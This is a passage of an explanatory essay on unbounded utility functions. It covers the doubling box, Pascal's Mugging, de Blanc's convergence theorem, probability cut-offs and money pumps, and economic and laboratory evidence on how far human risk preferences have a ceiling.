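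Another commenter objected that a finite mind doesn't have to repeat itself if it can write things down. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has finitely many internal states but an unlimited tape, and it can behave differently in the same state depending on what it reads on the tape. With unlimited paper, the owner could count to any number, so there would be no longest wait. The commenter anticipated the reply that the world is finite too, and answered that a finite world would also have no room for the box. Mestroyer's solution therefore needs a world that limits the owner's paper but not the size of the prizes.

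A more practical suggestion was to build a machine that opens the box when the machine's reliability starts to decline faster than the prize grows. For the doubling box, this happens when the machine has at least a 50% chance of breaking down before the next day. For the limited box, it happens within days or weeks for any machine that people could build.

The remaining option is to settle for nearly the best. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If your utility has a ceiling, they suggest picking a very large number of years, which gets you very close to that ceiling. If your utility is linear in years, even this vague advice is unavailable unless you choose an arbitrary threshold. Otherwise, you can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two.

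Meacham adopts a rule that covers both cases. When no option is best, the agent may choose any option whose expected utility is within a tiny distance of the least upper bound. If there is no such bound, the agent may choose any option worth at least some very large number of utilons. If "tiny" means a thousandth of a utilon, the owner of the limited box may open it from day 14 on. If "very large" means a thousand utilons, the owner of the doubling box may open hers from day 11 on.

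The second threshold is more arbitrary than the first. The first can be restated as a share of the ceiling, so that the owner has to secure 99.99% of the possible utility, whatever unit she measures it in. The second depends entirely on the unit. If she measures her utility in units a thousand times as large, the same rule makes her wait about ten days longer, although her preferences haven't changed. She can't use a share instead, because the utility available to her has no upper limit. If she opens the box on day 11, she gets 1,024 utilons, less than a thousandth of what she would have had on day 21.

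## Whether the prizes could be delivered or believed

An agent whose utility has no ceiling might still be safe if nobody could fill the box. Suppose its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips that exist, and the box holds one paperclip on the first day and twice as many each day after that. On day 267, the box would have to hold more than 10<sup>80</sup> paperclips, and 10<sup>80</sup> is a common rough estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even one-atom paperclips would therefore run out in less than nine months.

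For this agent, a limit on the supply of paperclips works like a cap on utility. If at most 10<sup>80</sup> paperclips can exist, an agent that starts with one can double its total 265 times. With a 51% chance of winning each round, it accepts every gamble, and its chance of winning all 265 is about 3 in 10<sup>78</sup>. It will almost certainly lose long before a shortage of atoms ends the game.

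Commenters under Mestroyer's 2012 post answered objections from physics partly by arguing that utility need not track the quantity of matter. The same atoms can make a heap of rubbish or an orchestra, and expected utility theory doesn't limit how much more the orchestra can be worth. But if a fixed amount of matter can take only finitely many forms, one of them must be at least as good as all the others, so the doublings still end. The doublings could continue for a very long time before then, because 10<sup>80</sup> particles with only two states each have 2^(10<sup>80</sup>) possible arrangements.

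The other reply was that a thought experiment may change the physics. This reply is fair, because exposure depends on what an agent wants, whether or not anyone can supply it. An agent that would value 10<sup>81</sup> paperclips ten times as much as 10<sup>80</sup> is exposed even in a universe too small to hold either number of paperclips.

The agent also can't be certain that the physics is right. Suppose the box already holds as much as known physics allows, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the doublings can continue anyway. If they can't, the box breaks and yields nothing. Waiting for twenty more doublings is then worth 2<sup>20</sup>/1,000,000, or about 1.05, times what the box holds now, so the agent prefers to wait. If the chance is one in a trillion, forty more doublings are enough. Physical limits therefore protect an agent with no ceiling on its utility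 only if it is confident enough in those limits to offset the size of the prizes.

### Doubting the promise

A sensible owner would trust the box less as its promises grew. Let her credence, the probability she gives to the box paying what it promises on day n, be 2^(−n²/20). The promised prize is 2<sup>n−1</sup> utilons, so opening the box on day n has an expected utility of

2<sup>n−1</sup> × 2^(−n²/20) = 2^(n − 1 − n²/20).

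| Day | Promised utilons | Credence that the box pays | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 16 | 42% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 512 | 3.1% | 16 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 0.04% | 6.7 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.0001% | 0.5 |

Her best day is day 10, although she thinks there is a 31 in 32 chance that the box will be empty. Each extra day doubles the prize, but it cuts her credence by less than half up to day 10 and by more than half after that. Growing doubt alone wouldn't guarantee a best day, because a steady fall of 40% a day would act like a discount factor of 0.6 and leave her without one.

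If her doubt depends only on the date, Omega can overcome it with a faster-growing box, just as it can overcome discounting. She does better if her doubt depends on the size of the promise. Suppose that, regardless of when Omega makes the promise, she gives 512 utilons a credence of 1/32, 16,384 utilons a credence of 0.04%, and so on. Then no promise is worth more than 16 utilons to her, and a faster-growing box only reaches its highest value to her sooner.

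To an agent, a promise of S utilons is worth S multiplied by her credence that it will be kept. If her credence is 1/S, every promise is worth one utilon and she has no reason to prefer a larger one. If it is 1/√S, a promise of a million utilons is worth a thousand and a promise of a trillion is worth a million, so her doubts don't protect her.

The same calculation decides a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, which grew out of informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, describes a stranger who promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in exchange for a little money. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you give a fixed chance that he can deliver any amount he names, he can keep raising the promise until its expected utility exceeds the price. Giving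 each promise some chance is not enough for this to work, since the owner in the table does that too and he could never get more than 16 utilons' worth of money out of her.

One argument supports a credence of about 1/N in a promise that affects N other people. If the fates of N people depend on one person's decision, hardly anyone can be that person, so you should be very surprised to find that it is you. The argument works less well for a promise of N years of your own life, since nobody else has to be in an unusual position for you to live that long.

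Some participants in the discussion of the Lifespan Dilemma, in which Omega trades ever longer lives for slightly worse odds, measured the size of a promise by the length of a computer program. Program length is a weak basis for doubt, because a very short program can print an enormous number; 10^(10^10) takes only a few characters to write. Even if each new layer of exponents cut your credence a thousandfold, the extra years would more than make up for it, provided you valued every year equally.

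One suggestion applied the measure to utility instead, so that the utility of living N years would be only about the length of the shortest program that prints N. Wei Dai answered this slow-growing function with uncomputably large lifespans.

The sceptic asked how Omega would describe these lifespans and convince him that they were large enough. The reply was to use the busy beaver function, where BusyBeaver(n) is roughly the largest number that any program of length n can print before it halts. "BusyBeaver(10<sup>n</sup>) years" takes only a few characters to write, but the shortest program that prints the number is about 10<sup>n</sup> long. Raising n by one makes that program ten times as long, so by his own measure the new lifespan is worth ten times as much, and he should accept any cut in his chances smaller than tenfold.

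Another reply was that if nobody could convince him, his utility function was effectively bounded. That is true of how he would respond to offers he doesn't believe. But someone who refuses the lifespan only because he distrusts Omega still values the prizes, whereas someone with a bounded utility function would refuse even if she were sure that Omega would deliver.

### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) proves that an agent with no ceiling on its utility cannot have credences that shrink fast enough for every possible prize if it keeps an open mind in a particular sense.

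The agent faces an unknown environment, represented by a function that takes a whole number (what the agent does) and returns another (what happens). It has tried finitely many inputs and seen the results. De Blanc assumes that:

- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen;
- a computer program can calculate, for each such function, a positive number that the agent's probability for it never falls below;
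- the agent's utility for outputs has no bound, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded function that a program can calculate.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined, because the sum that would define it doesn't converge.

The proof uses a version of the busy beaver function. Given a numbered list of all possible programs and an untried input, B(x) is the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives for that input. B repeatedly exceeds every function that a program can calculate. If it didn't, some program could calculate a function that always stays ahead of B, and we could then write a program whose output exceeded B's value at that program's number.

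For each of the record-setting programs behind B, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed, but for the untried input it returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. The agent's probability for this hypothesis may be tiny, but by the second assumption it can't shrink faster than some computable rate, and the records can grow faster than that. Probability multiplied by utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value infinitely often, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

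A bounded utility function always has a finite expected value, so a computable utility function avoids the problem if and only if it is bounded.

The agent in the table escapes because she considers only one box and has a credence designed for it. An agent that satisfies de Blanc's assumptions also has to consider every other way in which a short program could produce an enormous prize. It has this problem even without an offer from Omega, because it already gives small credences to outcomes with such prizes. Opening the box, waiting and going for a walk all have undefined expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose among them or to conclude that it should wait forever.

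*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. This agent compares policies, which specify an action for every possible history, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of its perceptions. If a computable utility function on those sequences has no ceiling, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If it also has no floor, the expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't help, because the hypotheses that cause the problem all predict exactly what the agent has seen so far.

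de Blanc thought his most questionable assumption might be that utility depends on perceptions, which is like assuming that a person cares about her *perception* of her family and not about her family. He pointed out that the result might not hold for other kinds of utility function. Another way out is to consider fewer hypotheses. An agent that gives zero probability to there ever being more than 10<sup>80</sup> paperclips has nothing to fear from larger numbers, but no evidence could then change its mind.

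A third possibility is a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper bound, yet he says every policy has a finite expected utility. Wei Dai attacked a similar suggestion, but the two results are compatible because de Blanc's agent relies on its own probabilities, while the agent in the Lifespan Dilemma believes the odds that Omega states. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution.

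An agent could try to compare infinite expectations instead of avoiding them. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) does this with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Its theory gives the St. Petersburg gamble a relatively small infinite value. But the paper warns of fanaticism, here meaning that any finite chance of an infinitely valuable option, however small, beats every finitely valuable option. It adds that large finite prizes cause similar trouble, so the solution, if there is one, may not lie in the treatment of infinity.

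### Ignoring small chances

Doubt about the prize can't protect an agent who believes the offer, even when the odds of winning are terrible. Kosonen's thesis opens with a story in which Satan offers to toss a coin for Pascal. Heads brings bliss on other planets until the end of the universe, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain, after which Satan returns with the same offer. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one heads in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. But Satan promises a thousand googolplex happy planets for heads, and Pascal, who adds up happy days without limit, accepts. When Satan realises that he misread the odds and they are far worse, he raises the number of planets to match, and Pascal is delighted.

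Kosonen points out that the long run in this story is almost certainly a billion years of torture, although people often defend maximising expected utility by saying that it almost certainly does best in the long run. Some philosophers think Pascal should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

A player who ignores any chance below one in a million might face a gamble that has a 51% chance of doubling her utility each round and otherwise ruins her. Her chance of winning twenty rounds is 0.51<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.4 in a million, and her chance of winning twenty-one is about 0.7 in a million. If she judges whole plans, she treats a plan of twenty-one rounds as worthless. Each round up to the twentieth raises the plan's expected utility by 2%, so she plans on twenty.

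This gives her very little protection, since she will still play a game that she has only about a 1-in-700,000 chance of surviving. Even with a cut-off of 1%, she would play six rounds, with a 1.8% chance of surviving them all. The cut-off acts as a minimum chance of success, as the limit on total risk does for someone with a ceiling, but it doesn't depend on how good her life already is.

If she judges each round separately, the cut-off never affects her, because every round offers a 51% chance, and she plays until she is ruined. The same happens if she makes a fresh plan after each win. After winning twenty rounds, she has a 1.4-in-a-million chance of winning another twenty, so the new plan looks as good as the first did. To stop at twenty, she has to keep counting the odds from the start of the game, including risks she has already survived.

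Kosonen gives a similar example called Discounter's Ruin, with a deliberately high cut-off just below 1%. The first gamble has a 1% chance of winning $10 and otherwise costs a cent. A winner can stake the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, then the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $10 million, and so on. Someone who considers the gambles one at a time accepts them all, although her chance of winning even the first two is 1 in 10,000, far below her cut-off.

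The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a related problem for repeated choices in 2016, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. In the doubling game, that means judging the whole plan. Kosonen argues that this reply doesn't help with a different problem, in which someone can make the agent pay and get nothing in return.

A cut-off also conflicts with what it means for one prize to be worth twice as much as another. If A is worth twice as much as B, the player should prefer any chance of A that is more than half her chance of B. She does at ordinary odds, but she won't exchange a 1.5-in-a-million chance of B for a 0.8-in-a-million chance of A, because she treats the second chance as zero. One forum user concluded that unbounded utility has no specific meaning for such a person. Another replied that the ratio still describes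 her choices at ordinary odds, which is true, but her choices violate the axiom of independence.

### The money pump

This violation makes the player exploitable. Rounds twenty and twenty-one of the doubling game illustrate the argument in Kosonen's thesis. Suppose the player values money linearly and has a free ticket with a 1.4-in-a-million chance of winning $1,048,576, which is $1 doubled twenty times. If the ticket wins, she may exchange the money for a 51% chance of twice as much.

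She knows she would make the exchange, because 51% is far above her cut-off. She therefore regards the ticket as a 0.7-in-a-million chance of about $2.1 million, which is below her cut-off, so she counts it as worthless. Someone now offers her a ticket for ten cents with the original odds and prize but no chance to exchange the winnings. Its odds are above her cut-off and it is worth about $1.49 to her, so she buys it. But she could have had the same gamble for free by keeping the first ticket and declining the exchange.

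She could avoid this and keep the free ticket by choosing whatever looks best at the moment and ignoring what she will do later. But Kosonen shows that a reversed version of the scheme exploits this habit. Suppose she starts with a 0.7-in-a-million chance of $2.1 million. She pays ten cents to replace it with a 1.4-in-a-million chance of half as much, and if that ticket wins, she takes the 51% gamble. She ends up with the prospects she started with, minus ten cents.

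Alternatively, she could resolve at the start to decline the exchange and then keep her resolution. Kosonen is willing to accept this when only gains are at stake, but not when a terrible outcome is possible. Suppose the player has a two-in-a-million chance of reaching a gamble, and otherwise gets a barely positive outcome. The gamble has a 49% chance of a catastrophe and a 51% chance of the same barely positive outcome. If she reaches it, she may swap it for an outcome that is neither good nor bad.

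At the start, the chance of the catastrophe is 0.98 in a million, which she ignores. Swapping would give her a two-in-a-million chance of getting nothing, which is above the cut-off, so she resolves not to swap. If she then reaches the gamble, keeping that resolution means accepting a 49% chance of a catastrophe, however bad, to gain something barely better than nothing. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable theory recommends making this choice". A player who wouldn't keep that resolution would still lock in the choice beforehand if she could, so the objection doesn't depend on anyone exploiting her.

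Kosonen also considers rules that forbid a player to pay for what she could keep for free. A player who follows such a rule can still pay twenty cents for something she could have bought for ten. A broader rule against paying more than necessary prevents this, but an exploiter can get around it by slightly changing the odds on the second ticket, so that the player is no longer buying exactly the same thing.

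A defender of the cut-off could say that the player never really had the free option, because she was always going to make the exchange. Kosonen replies that the argument is against her preferences, so they can't be defended on the grounds that they left her without a better choice.

Cut-offs also conflict with the axiom of continuity. If the chance of a very good prize is just below the cut-off, the player will pay a fixed sum to raise it just above, however small the increase. Kosonen finds this less worrying, since the player at least gets some improvement in her odds, and mentions that a defender might make the cut-off vague.

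*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024), the published version of the argument, concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the plausibility of ignoring small probabilities. But an agent that counts every probability and has no ceiling on its utility can also be exploited. Kosonen's thesis cites work by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Isaacs showing that such agents violate versions of independence for infinitely many outcomes, which makes them vulnerable to other money pumps. A player whose utility has a ceiling that isn't very high and a floor that isn't very low would have little need to ignore small probabilities, because a tiny chance of any prize would already be worth very little to her.

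## What measured human preferences look like

wedrifid doubted that most human-like preferences contain endless doublings. That is a claim about people, and economists have a great deal of data that bears on it, though nearly all of the data are about money.

### The dividing line for money

Economists usually describe someone's attitude to financial risk with one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If u′(x) is the utility of one more dollar to a person who has x dollars, and u″(x) is the rate at which that utility changes as she gets richer, the coefficient is

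γ = −x × u″(x) / u′(x).

γ is roughly the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to a person when her wealth rises by 1%. At γ = 0, every dollar is worth the same to her. At γ = 2, doubling her wealth makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much.

If γ is the same at every level of wealth, her utility function has to be x<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), or ln x when γ is exactly 1. When γ is below 1, the exponent is positive and utility grows without limit, as it does for the square root, which has a γ of ½. The logarithm has no ceiling either. When γ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so utility is a negative number that rises toward a ceiling of zero as x grows. The function 1 − w/x has a γ of 2, so it also has a ceiling.

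A person's distance from the utility ceiling also depends on γ. If γ is above 1, she holds x, and she would keep w after a loss, then she has already covered 1 − (w/x)<sup>γ−1</sup> of the distance from the utility of w to the ceiling.

| γ | Holding 2w | Holding 10w | Holding 100w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

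If γ is 5, no offer could double the utility of someone who has at least twice what she would keep if she lost. If γ is 1.1, an offer could double her utility even if she has a hundred times what she would keep.

### Estimates from saving and investing

One way to estimate γ is to compare changes in people's spending with changes in asset returns. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a person as she spends more. The method works because a person who plans ahead spends until a dollar today is worth as much to her as that dollar plus its investment returns would be worth later. Economists call this condition the consumption Euler equation.

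Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. In most of this literature a single parameter controls both dislike of risk and willingness to shift spending from one year to another, so they kept only the studies that separate the two. The median estimate is 3.77 overall, 1.26 in economics journals and 17.82 in finance journals, where researchers tend to work from asset prices.

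These figures are probably too high. A negative estimate would mean that people enjoy risk, so a researcher who gets one suspects a mistake and tries something else. An estimate of 40 also looks odd, but there is no obvious cutoff for rejecting high estimates. If researchers discard strange low numbers more often than strange high ones, the published average rises. After correcting for this, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova's *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025) puts the mean at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

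So the finance estimates mostly fall above 1, where utility has a ceiling, and the economics estimates fall almost exactly at 1, the dividing line. Five of the correction methods give economics values of 0.37, 0.47, 0.91, 1.09 and 1.17. The method that gives 0.37 also puts finance below 1, at 0.63, and Elminejad and colleagues think it may be conceptually the best suited to these data. When they instead calculated what a study with their preferred design would find, they got 1.24 for economics (95% credible interval −10.25 to 12.73) and 7.16 for finance (−3.85 to 18.17). These intervals are too wide to show whether utility has a ceiling.

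The estimates also don't show what *most* people's preferences are. Three quarters of them come from American data, and many model a whole economy as one household. A mean of 1 could come from a population where everybody is near 1, or from one where half the people are at 0.2 and half at 1.8. Half of the second population would be exposed and half immune. Estimates for stockholders are about 6 lower than those for mixed samples, other things being equal, which is some evidence of such variation.

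Economists who choose a value of relative risk aversion for their models, rather than estimating it, tend to choose a high one. Elminejad and colleagues found 446 such choices in 200 studies, with a median of 6 and a most common value of 10. In most of these models, household utility therefore has a ceiling, but only because of the value the economists chose.

### Rabin's small bets

Small bets seem to provide much stronger evidence of a ceiling on utility. Many people would refuse a coin flip that loses them $100 or wins them $110. Matthew Rabin (2000) showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that an expected utility maximiser who refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip, however much she could win.

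A rough version of the argument takes only a few lines. If she refuses the bet at wealth W, the $110 above W adds no more utility than the $100 below it. Each dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, so a dollar at W + 110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at W − 100. Those two points are $210 apart. Since she refuses at every W, the value of a dollar drops by at least an eleventh with every further $210. The most that any fortune could add to her utility is therefore

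210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)<sup>2</sup> + …) = 2,310

times the value of a dollar at her present wealth. Losses work the other way, with each $210 lost making the next dollar at least 10% more precious. A loss of $1,640 then costs her at least as much utility as any gain could bring. Rabin's more careful argument gets the figure down to $1,000, and he gives many other examples.

| Always refuses an even chance to | Must also refuse an even chance to |
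|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | Lose $10,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | Lose $2,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Lose $20,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $10,000 or gain $12,500 | Lose $60,000 or gain any amount |

The sum of 2,310 is finite, so this woman's utility function has a ceiling, and she is not exposed to doubling-box gambles for money. But she is also very close to that ceiling. By the same arithmetic, if she has $50,000, she would turn down all the money in the world if getting it meant a one-in-six-billion chance of losing what she has.

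Hardly anyone has preferences like that, and the coefficients show how badly the model fits. Someone with $50,000 who refuses the $100 bet needs a γ of about 45, and someone with $1 million needs about 900. Estimates from saving and investing vary widely, but they are all far lower. Rich people also refuse such bets. *Anomalies in expected utility theory* reports that 71% of a group of private banking clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a modest bet in their favour.

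Many economists therefore take Rabin's result as evidence that expected utility of wealth is the wrong explanation for such refusals. Rabin himself explains them by loss aversion, meaning that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position and weigh a loss more than an equal gain. They also consider each bet in isolation. He recalls a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused a single coin flip to lose $100 or gain $200. A hundred of those flips together have an expected profit of $5,000 and only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing money, so almost anyone would like them. Yet if the colleague maximised expected utility and would refuse the single flip over a wide enough range of wealth, he would have to refuse the hundred as well.

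Some economists object that the result applies only to utility defined over total wealth, and that people could maximise the expected utility of their income instead. Others reply that if utility depends on changes from a starting point, the theory is no longer expected utility as its founders meant it. This dispute is partly about terminology. For someone facing a doubling box, it matters more that refusing small bets may show nothing about how good the best prizes are.

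Dropping expected utility doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* shows that similar arguments apply to many alternative theories.

### Gambles in the laboratory

Loss aversion is one part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as a description of how people actually choose. The theory also has separate value curves for gains and losses, and a function that turns each probability into a decision weight.

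*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of these curves from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. For gains, the average coefficient is 0.33, with a credible interval from 0.31 to 0.36. This is far below 1, so a curve with this coefficient has no ceiling. The value of a gain rises with its 0.67th power, so a gain has to be about 2.8 times as large to be worth twice as much.

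This estimate isn't directly comparable with the estimates from saving, because its curve starts at whatever the person already has, while theirs covers everything she consumes. Taken literally, though, it describes someone who would keep gambling. With these average parameters, the same curve for losses, and a loss aversion of 2, which is about what another meta-analysis found, she would stake all her wealth on a 51% chance of gaining 2.7 times that amount. If she won, she would accept the same terms again. No participant in a laboratory ever faced such a choice, and the formula gives an answer only because a power function is defined for every amount.

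Researchers also choose which formula to fit. About 82% of the estimates in Imai and colleagues' collection come from power functions, 6% from straight lines and 12% from exponential functions like 1 − e<sup>−cx</sup>. An exponential curve that bends downwards always has a ceiling, so a researcher who picks one has assumed, before collecting any data, that risk-averse participants are immune. Another researcher who fits a power function to the same choices and gets 0.33 will conclude that the participants are exposed.

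The experimental method was the best predictor of the estimates. Utility looked less curved when participants worked through a list of choices than when they faced one pair of options at a time. Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies might explain this. But if the method is responsible, a person may not have a single utility curve that can be extended to enormous prizes.

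The decision weights are a problem for the measuring procedure that this subject relies on. That procedure infers a prize's worth from the chance p that someone would accept, which assumes that she takes p at face value, but people on average don't. Imai and colleagues put their sensitivity to probabilities at 0.68, where 1 would mean taking them at face value.

With one of the standard weighting functions, those averages turn a 51% chance into a weight of 50.2%, a negligible change, but a 0.1% chance into a weight of about 0.9%. A woman who is just willing to trade her present life for a 0.1% chance of some prize would seem to value the prize a thousand times as much as that life. If she weights chances like the average participant, she values it only about 113 times as much, and she has room for at least six doublings instead of at least nine. Answers like Yudkowsky's and Wei Dai's, about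 a 0.1% chance of healing the world, may overstate the prize's value to them in the same way.

### Bids for the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game looks like a more direct test because its prizes keep doubling, from $1 to $2 to $4 and so on. Most people will pay very little to play. When 220 people stated a price, the median was $1.50, though the bids ranged from nothing to $50,000.

Diminishing returns alone can't explain such low bids. Under Bernoulli's logarithm, even a man who owns nothing should value the game at 2 ducats. Cramer's cap can't explain the bids either. Someone who values every dollar equally up to a cap would value the game at $1.50 only if the cap were $2, and nobody thinks the third dollar is worthless.

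The bids also barely changed when the researchers limited the number of tosses. A game with at most three tosses has an expected value of $2.50, and one with at most fifteen has $8.50, but people offered $1.50 or $2 in either case. They seem to have priced the game by its usual payout of a dollar or two. If the prizes for the fourth to the fifteenth toss made no difference to the bids, we can't infer from the bids how people value the prizes for the fiftieth.

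In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 participants at the University of Magdeburg nine bets, each a St. Petersburg game with a capped number of tosses. Bet N allowed up to N tosses. It paid €2 if the first heads came on the first toss, €4 if it came on the second, €8 if it came on the third and so on, and nothing if heads never came. The average payout was N euros, and the bet cost 25 cents less than that. Participants paid with their own money, and a random draw decided which one of their nine decisions counted.

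Someone who values every euro equally should accept all nine bets, but only four of the 30 people did. The share who accepted fell from 87% at one toss to 80% at three, 53% at five and 17% at nine, when the bet cost €8.75 and could pay as much as €512. Overall, people refused 47% of the bets.

This is good evidence against linear utility, if refusals reflect utility at all, but poor evidence for any particular curve. A participant with logarithmic utility would refuse the ninth bet only if her total wealth were below about €1,700. Many students have less than that in the bank, but Bernoulli counted the ability to earn a living as part of a person's wealth, and by that measure almost no students are so poor. Something other than logarithmic utility of lifetime wealth must therefore explain most of the refusals. Rabin raised the same worry about small bets.

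A follow-up experiment suggests that curvature matters even less. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues reversed the game. Fifteen students could accept N euros to play a game of up to N tosses, in which they paid back €2, €4, €8 and so on, depending on when heads first came up. The expected result was zero for every N. People often take risks to avoid losses, and anyone with this preference should find longer games more attractive. None of the fifteen students behaved this way. Refusals rose from 40% with one toss to 67% with three, and kept rising in longer games.

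The researchers then replaced money with time. Students had to sit in a laboratory cabin without books or phones for a time set by lottery. A separate group of 36 generally preferred the riskier of two waits, yet the 50 students who faced St. Petersburg lotteries over waiting time refused them in the familiar pattern. The groups were small and made up of different people. Still, if a taste for risk doesn't make the longer games attractive, diminishing returns can't be the only reason people avoid them.

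Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, favours an explanation the Bernoullis also discussed, that people disregard outcomes below some level of probability. He tries to estimate that level from what participants in his experiment will pay. But people who disregard unlikely outcomes should be glad to play the reversed game, in which the unlikely outcomes are the terrible ones, and the students in Magdeburg were not. The explanation also fits badly with the laboratory averages, in which people give small chances too much weight. Perhaps people ignore small chances when they have to price a long list of outcomes and overweight them when they have only two to compare, but the experiments so far don't settle this.

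Cox, Kroll and colleagues also object to explaining the paradox with a ceiling on utility, because an agent with bounded utility will be implausibly averse to large risks. How averse she is depends on how close her utility already is to the ceiling. The woman in Rabin's example is absurdly cautious because she is very close to hers. Someone whose utility is a millionth of its ceiling could accept a 99.99% chance of ruin for a good enough prize.

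### Years of life and lives saved

There is less evidence about longer lives, and it is harder to interpret. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in 2013, the median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and 56% said they wouldn't want treatments that let people live to 120. If a 50-year-old who expects to reach 80 literally considers 90 ideal, her best outcome is 40 more years instead of 30, and no number of years would double her utility. But many respondents were probably picturing decades of frailty, and they were naming an ideal age rather than choosing between gambles.

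Health economists often count a year in full health as one unit whenever it comes, which makes utility linear in years, with no ceiling. They then usually discount later years, which creates a ceiling. At a steady rate of 3% a year, an endless healthy life is worth about 33 undiscounted years. Someone with 40 healthy years ahead of her is at 70% of this ceiling, so no number of extra years could double her utility. At 1% she is at 33%, and her utility can double once, which would take about 108 healthy years in total. Without discounting, it can keep doubling indefinitely. However, the discount rate is a convention for comparing medical treatments, and analysts didn't obtain it by asking people whether they would gamble for a thousand years of life.

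Doctors have asked patients about shorter periods. In the 1970s, Barbara McNeil and colleagues interviewed 14 people with lung cancer and found that some cared so much about the next few years that radiation suited them better than surgery, which offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of death during the operation. This is a clear case of diminishing returns on years within a human lifespan.

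The best-known finding about how people value saving lives is that they hardly respond to the number saved. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

If value is modeled as a power of the number of birds, fitting the first and last of these answers gives an exponent of about 0.02, so doubling the value takes roughly 350 trillion times as many birds. That function is almost flat but has no upper limit, and a function that levels off at $90 fits just as well. The answers also reflect people's budgets, since a household that gives $80 for 2,000 birds can't give $8,000 for 200,000, however much it cares.

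People show a similar pattern when they value saving lives. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. No utility function that depends only on the number of lives saved can produce both answers, because 9,000 lives justified the grant in the first case but not in the second. People were apparently responding partly to the share of threatened people who would be saved.

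People in the bird survey would probably not stand by valuing such different numbers of birds almost equally. Each person saw only one number and never had to decide whether a hundred times as many birds should matter more. Someone who sees both numbers can notice that she has given them nearly the same value, and may well want to revise one of her answers. Until she has made that comparison, her answer shows how she reacts to a question, which is weaker evidence about what she values.

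### Beyond the observed range

All these studies involve finite prizes, mostly quite small ones. Such data can show how utility curves between the smallest and largest amounts that people chose among, but not whether it has a ceiling, because that depends on how utility behaves at larger amounts.

Any utility function that fits a person's choices up to $10 million can be extended beyond that amount either as a straight line, with every further dollar adding the same small amount of utility, or as a curve that bends gently towards a ceiling. Both extensions fit every choice she has made, but only the straight line is exposed to doubling-box gambles.

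Rabin's theorem has the same limit. His examples of people who refuse a bet however large the gain assume that they refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. He also considers a risk-averse person known only to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. If she has $340,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. That refusal is still absurd, but she may accept the bet if the gain is larger, and her utility may have no ceiling.

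Constant relative risk aversion seems to avoid the problem because a single number, γ, covers all amounts, but the conclusion then depends on getting that number exactly right. Suppose one woman has a γ of 0.9 and another has a γ of 1.1. Instead of a coin flip that would leave her with either $50,000 or $200,000, the first would accept ending up with about $102,400 for certain, and the second about $97,600. It would take a careful experiment to tell them apart.

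Suppose each woman has $100,000 and would keep $1,000 after a loss. The first woman's utility doubles at $2.3 million, again at $173 million, again at $35 billion, and continues doubling without limit as her wealth grows. The second woman's utility doubles at $658 million, and no amount of money would double it again. The credible intervals for γ are at least a hundred times as wide as the difference between the two women's γ values, and either woman's γ could change if she became a billionaire.

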